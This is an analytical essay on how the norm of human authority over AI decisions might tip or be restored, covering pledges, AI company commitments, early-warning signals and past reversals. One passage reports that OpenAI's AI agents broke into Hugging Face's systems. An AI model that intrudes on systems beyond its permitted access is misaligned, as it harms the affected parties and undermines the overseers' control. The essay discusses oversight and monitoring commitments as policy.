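Conditional pledges are good for starting a change but can be fragile afterwards. Suppose ten insurers each promise to keep human reviewers who can overrule the AI, as long as at least six of the other nine do. The agreement survives if three insurers leave, because each of the remaining seven still has six partners. If a fourth leaves, each of the remaining six has only five partners, so the promise no longer binds any of them. The pledge has created a tipping point that might not have existed otherwise.

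People may also learn nothing new from a pledge to keep a norm, since most of them already assume that others will follow it. A pledge would help most where people wrongly think the norm has lost support, like the radiologists who assume their colleagues would let AI decide. But if few people sign, a pledge campaign could backfire, as the announcement about reusable mugs did.

Hospitals could copy the footbinding pledge more closely by also promising to refer patients only to hospitals where a doctor can overrule the AI. That would stop hospitals that keep the norm from losing these referrals to cheaper rivals, and it would penalise any hospital that gave the AI the final say.

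### How much do committed defenders help?

An organisation that pledges to uphold the norm, and will honour that pledge whatever happens, changes from a conditional follower into a committed defender. The basic naming game has no such defenders, but *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) adds a second committed group that always uses the old name. For some sizes of the two groups, whichever name is dominant at first can remain dominant. For other sizes, there is only one stable outcome.

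We can work out what this means for challengers from the game's equations, for a very large group in which anyone can meet anyone.

| Committed defenders of the old name | Committed challengers needed to tip the group |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 15% |
| More than about 16% | No tipping point |

A few defenders raise the critical mass surprisingly little, but they have a larger effect on what happens after the group tips. With 10% defenders and just enough challengers to tip the group, about 78% of the group ends up knowing only the new name, whereas without defenders everyone does. Once defenders exceed about 16% of the group, it no longer tips suddenly. Instead, the new name becomes more common gradually as the number of challengers grows, and it overtakes the old one only when challengers outnumber defenders.

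Both figures are higher when people have longer memories. With the twelve-name memory that fitted the laboratory experiment, challengers need 24% if there are no defenders, and the tipping point disappears when defenders exceed about 32%.

It also matters who pledges. Suppose 10% of the group in the drift example pledge never to switch, and keep their word.

| Who pledges | Average threshold at which the norm collapses |
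|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% |
| The 10% with the highest thresholds | 29% |
| A random 10% | 28% |
| The 10% with the lowest thresholds | 19% |

Pledges help prevent the collapse when they come from the members readiest to switch, who would otherwise start the cascade. Pledges from the most loyal members do nothing to prevent it, because these people would have been the last to switch anyway. But the organisations most willing to pledge to keep human authority are probably those that had the least intention of giving it up, so a long list of signatories may offer very little protection.

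### What have governments and AI companies promised?

Few of the prominent AI commitments address who makes decisions. The clearest exception came in November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement applied the human-authority norm to perhaps the most consequential decision of all, but it set up no inspections, so neither country can check that the other is honouring it. A president could also keep the final say and still depend on an AI system's judgement of whether an attack was under way.

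Most later commitments are about other things. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, concerns how fast companies develop AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, concerns safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

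- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board.

A company could meet all four conditions and still sell an insurer an AI system that refuses claims and that nobody can overrule. The accord covers whether AI companies can control their models, including whether the models break into other computer systems. Control matters for human authority because people can't overrule a system they don't control, but the accord doesn't cover who should make the decisions.

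The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. In December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the government. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make a breach easier to notice, though nobody has promised to punish one.

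### How have the companies kept their word so far?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised the same, calling it "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure at the time because in July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's pledge had drawn a matching one from its rival, much as a conditional pledge is meant to do.

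The two companies then acted differently. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

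Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

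On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI described METR's assignment, which covers a single large training run, as narrower than METR had proposed.

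OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't make the assessors' access like an employee's. They will still learn things that outsiders couldn't. Apollo, for instance, can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said.

The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* confirms that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord. A company can thus replace a demanding promise with an easier one and truthfully claim to be keeping its word. People could tell the difference here because Altman's pledge of "employee-like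 access" was fairly specific. If he had promised only to work closely with outside experts, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had fallen short.

### What happens when a company withdraws its pledge?

Anthropic had made a much more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of new models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

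The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the technology advances anyway, and the careful company loses its influence over how it develops. The argument against it is that the pledge no longer applies when competition is close, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. Both arguments seem to me to describe the incentives correctly, and together they suggest that a unilateral pledge is a weak defence against competitive pressure.

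The pledge concerned the pace of development, so dropping it didn't weaken human authority directly. But a visible withdrawal can change whether people expect others to keep similar pledges. Suppose a manager thinks the pledges in her field are either all firm, each with a 5% chance of breaking under pressure, or all soft, each with a 50% chance. If she considers the two equally likely, she gives any pledge a 27.5% chance of breaking. After she sees one organisation withdraw, she should think the pledges are ten times as likely to be soft as firm, and her estimate for each of the others rises to about 46%. If she would abandon her own pledge once she expected more than 40% of the others to break theirs, that one withdrawal would lead her to abandon it.

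An organisation that pledges and then delegates does more damage than one that never pledged, because others treat its conduct as a test of whether pledges are kept. If customers, staff and regulators don't object when it withdraws, other organisations learn that breaking a pledge has few consequences, and their normative expectations weaken along with their empirical ones.

An organisation can limit this damage by stating at the start the conditions under which its pledge would lapse. If it leaves because those conditions are met, others learn that circumstances have changed and have less reason to doubt everyone's sincerity. This works only if outsiders can check the conditions. They can count how many hospitals have left an agreement, but judging whether an AI company has a significant lead would be much harder.

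## Would a flip be visible in advance, and could it be undone?

A withdrawn pledge is a late warning, because the organisation has already decided to leave. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier warnings in other systems that barely change for years and then shift abruptly, such as a clear lake that turns murky.

They mostly look for critical slowing down, which means that a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe three symptoms:

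- recovery from a disturbance takes longer
- autocorrelation rises, meaning that each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, because less of a disturbance fades in between
- variance rises, because new disturbances add to old ones that haven't faded yet.

Some systems also flicker, moving back and forth between two states before settling in the new one.

The drift example shows this slowing. Suppose a few extra people switch for no particular reason, and let a be the fraction of that disturbance that remains after one round.

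| Mean threshold | Share who have switched | Part of the disturbance left after one round (a) | Rounds until less than a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4% | 8% | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1.2% | 21% | 2 |
| 0.30 | 4.4% | 62% | 5 |
| 0.295 | 5.4% | 73% | 8 |

If such disturbances happen at random in every round, the size of the resulting fluctuations is proportional to 1/√(1 − a²). The fluctuations are nearly 50% larger in the last row than in the first. Someone who measured the recovery time would therefore have reason to worry while the share of switchers was still small.

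Some evidence for these signals comes from outside models. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The researchers could compare the lake with an undisturbed one next to it, but anyone looking for such signals in the medical profession would have no equivalent comparison.

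### Why might the signals fail for a norm?

Researchers rarely have enough data on a norm. They would need nearly 40 measurements from each period to tell an autocorrelation of 0.21 from one of 0.62 with reasonable confidence. Collecting these with a yearly survey would take more than 70 years in total. Measuring more often helps only if people also respond to one another more often. Surveys add error too. If 5% of doctors have abandoned a norm, a survey of 500 doctors has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which could easily hide the fluctuations researchers are looking for. People may also hide their views from surveys, as Kuran's argument about surprise suggests.

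The signals also depend on a gradual approach to the tipping point. A large shock can push a system over while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, add that there is no critical slowing down when random fluctuations cause the change, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. In the earlier clinic example, the state lowered the tipping point in a day by waiving a legal penalty, and no record of the clinics' earlier behavior would have predicted the waiver.

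False alarms are also possible. AI adoption might fluctuate more because companies release new models more often, rather than because the norm is less stable. Scheffer and colleagues note that similar signals can appear before a change that is fast but has no true tipping point, so even if a warning is correct, we may not know what kind of change is coming.

Finally, unlike lakes, people react to forecasts. Traders who discover a pattern that predicts prices trade on it until it disappears. If researchers announced that doctors were about to give up their final say over AI, some doctors might organise to defend it, while others might conclude that their colleagues were giving it up and do the same.

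### How abruptly have norms changed in the past?

The largest body of evidence comes from spelling and word choice. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish through about five million texts published between 1800 and 2008. They compared three kinds of change:

- the Royal Spanish Academy, the official authority on the language, ruled on 23 spellings, for example replacing "quando" with "cuando"
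- American dictionaries and other informal authorities promoted 900 spellings, such as "center"
- writers changed the remaining forms with no authority deciding the matter, including the endings of 1,571 Spanish verbs.

The academy's rulings produced abrupt changes, which took about as long in 1815 as in 1954. The changes that dictionaries promoted were smoother and varied from word to word. For example, the American spelling "behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours".

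Changes that no authority directed were generally the slowest. For example, one of two equivalent endings for the Spanish past subjunctive fell from about 80% of uses to about 20% over two centuries.

Amato and colleagues fitted one model to all three groups. Each year, a share c of writers are committed to one form. Of the rest, a share γ follow the authority, and the others copy existing forms in proportion to how common they are. The distance between current usage and its final level is therefore multiplied each year by (1 − c)(1 − γ). With their estimates, the distance halves in about three years after an academy ruling, about 30 years under the influence of dictionaries, and nearly 140 years for the verb endings.

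This model has no tipping point. When no authority intervenes, each extra use of the new form leads to slightly less than one extra use the next year, so the change continues only because committed writers keep pushing it. The model's good fit means that a convention can be replaced completely without tipping, although a different model with thresholds might fit equally well.

Even with the abrupt changes, the academy seems partly to have endorsed shifts that were already under way, since the new spelling accounted for 42% of uses on average in the year of a ruling. Amato and colleagues also included only changes that happened, so we can't tell from their data how many conventions looked equally vulnerable but survived.

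Surveys of moral and health norms often show steady change too. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) describes public opinion on same-sex marriage as a possible social tipping point. Yet in Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise these marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, or about 1.6 points a year. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide with a single ruling in 2015, but support had been rising for two decades and was already 60%. The US government's National Health Interview Survey found that about 42% of adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% in 2022, an average fall of about half a point a year.

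But these surveys measured opinions and habits, not what people expected of one another. The belief that a guest may smoke without asking could have collapsed much faster than smoking itself, and a survey of who smokes would not have shown it.

### Do researchers call too many things tipping points?

Milkoreit and colleagues reviewed how 71 papers from different fields defined tipping points and found 23 features, many of them overlapping. They worry that the popular term makes very different changes look alike. Not one of the social science papers they examined actively used bifurcation theory, the mathematics behind tipping points in physics and ecology. They propose four conditions:

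- the system has more than one stable state
- the change is abrupt, or out of proportion to its cause
- feedback within the system drives the change
- the change is hard to reverse, at least on a timescale that matters to people.

Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, reduce these to self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They treat each as a matter of degree and rate the threshold as the weakest of the three in social systems, because people can see a threshold coming and act to move it. The spread of smartphones involved feedback and was hard to reverse, but it doesn't qualify as a tipping point because it lacked a sharp threshold.

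By these criteria, a rapid loss of human authority over AI wouldn't necessarily be a tipping point. At the software company where almost a third of code changes came to be merged without human review, the likely cause was that there was more code than the reviewers could check. We would need evidence that unreviewed changes led other engineers or companies to stop reviewing before calling that tipping.

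Abrams and colleagues also argue that a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once, so it is a mistake to look for a single critical percentage. In the formula for delegation, the tipping point likewise changes with the private gain, the sanctions and the pressure from others. We could therefore track the share of hospitals that delegate and still miss most of what makes the norm fragile.

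### What could we track now?

The table lists five indicators for human authority over AI.

| Indicator | What would suggest that the norm is weakening | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule rates | Reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors | A few figures, such as those from Utah's prescription pilot |
| Time spent on each review | Reviews get shorter while cases stay as difficult | Almost none, since employers hold the logs |
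| Sanctions for unreviewed decisions | Courts, regulators or employers stop punishing them | Court rulings and many regulators' decisions, but not employers' |
| Second-order beliefs | Professionals think fewer of their peers would object | Single surveys on related questions, but no regular series |
| Insurers' and courts' requirements | They stop asking for a human who can refuse | Laws and court rules, but few insurance contracts |

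A falling overrule rate can mean that an AI system has improved or that reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. If the system makes errors in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 4%, always correctly, they catch 80% of the errors. If overruling then falls to 0.8%, they may still be catching 80% of the errors of a system that now makes them in only 1% of cases. But if the system hasn't improved, they are catching just 16%. Employers can tell the two cases apart by planting errors and checking how many the reviewers catch, as in the experiments with doctors.

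Changes in sanctions may give the earliest warning, because the tipping point is very sensitive to them when the gain from delegating is high. With a gain of 4 and pressure of 3, a fall in the sanction from 5 to 4.5 lowers the tipping point from 12.5% to under 7%, before any more hospitals have delegated. Some sanctions are public, such as the $5,000 fine that a federal judge in New York imposed on two lawyers and their firm in 2023 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. If courts stopped imposing such fines while lawyers kept filing unchecked work, that would be a worrying sign.

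I think the most important gap in the data is second-order beliefs, or what people think others believe. It would cost little to ask a few hundred radiologists every six months how many of their colleagues would object to an AI diagnosis that no doctor could overrule. It would take many years to collect enough data to detect critical slowing down, but the surveys could show a fall in the expectations that support the norm before then.

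### Could organisations take the decision back?

Conventions can be reversed, as the return of the Spanish spelling "solo" showed. Ye and Zino suggest that "solo" may be easier to type on American keyboards, but Amato and colleagues note that the Royal Spanish Academy had also dropped "sólo" in 2010. Writers lost nothing by going back, and everyone still knew how to write the word without an accent.

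An organisation that has handed decisions to AI may face social or material obstacles to going back. Hospitals, for example, might each prefer to restore their doctors' authority but be unwilling to do so alone, which is a social obstacle. The obstacle is material if doctors have lost the skill to judge cases unaided, the hospital has dismissed reviewers, or its software no longer lets anyone stop a decision. We can separate the two by asking whether every hospital could restore human authority if it knew that all the others would too. If they could, the obstacle was social.

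Coordination is a much easier way to overcome a social obstacle than waiting for people's thresholds to rise. In the drift example, the old behaviour didn't return by itself when the mean threshold was back at 0.40. But the tipping point at that mean is 34%, so if slightly more than 66% of the group go back together, the rest will follow. A law or a joint announcement could achieve this.

Restoring the norm couldn't bring back reviewers who have left. An insurer that needs 20 reviewers and has kept two can at first restore human authority over only a tenth of its decisions. Such losses also make it more attractive to keep delegating. Suppose an insurer gains 2 by delegating and would face a sanction of 5 if it were the only one doing so. It would take its decisions back if all the other insurers did. But if retraining and rehiring would cost it the equivalent of 4, its gain from continuing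 to delegate would rise to 6, which exceeds the sanction, so it would carry on even if it were the only one.

England quickly restored human decisions in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set most A-level grades, which decide university places. Results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within four days of the results the government gave them whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the formula's.

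Neither kind of obstacle had had time to develop. Teachers were still in their jobs and had already submitted their grades, and a single government decision applied to every school at once. But the reversal inflated grades, with about 38% now an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

Michigan took much longer. From 2013 its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and penalise them, in many cases without an employee reviewing the decision. According to press reports, the agency laid off about a third of its staff around the time the system began. In 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. It later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and found that 93% were wrong. In both places the system was older and simpler than current AI, and its mistakes hurt people who could see that something had gone wrong.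 An AI system that made fewer or less visible mistakes might give an organisation little reason to return decisions to people.
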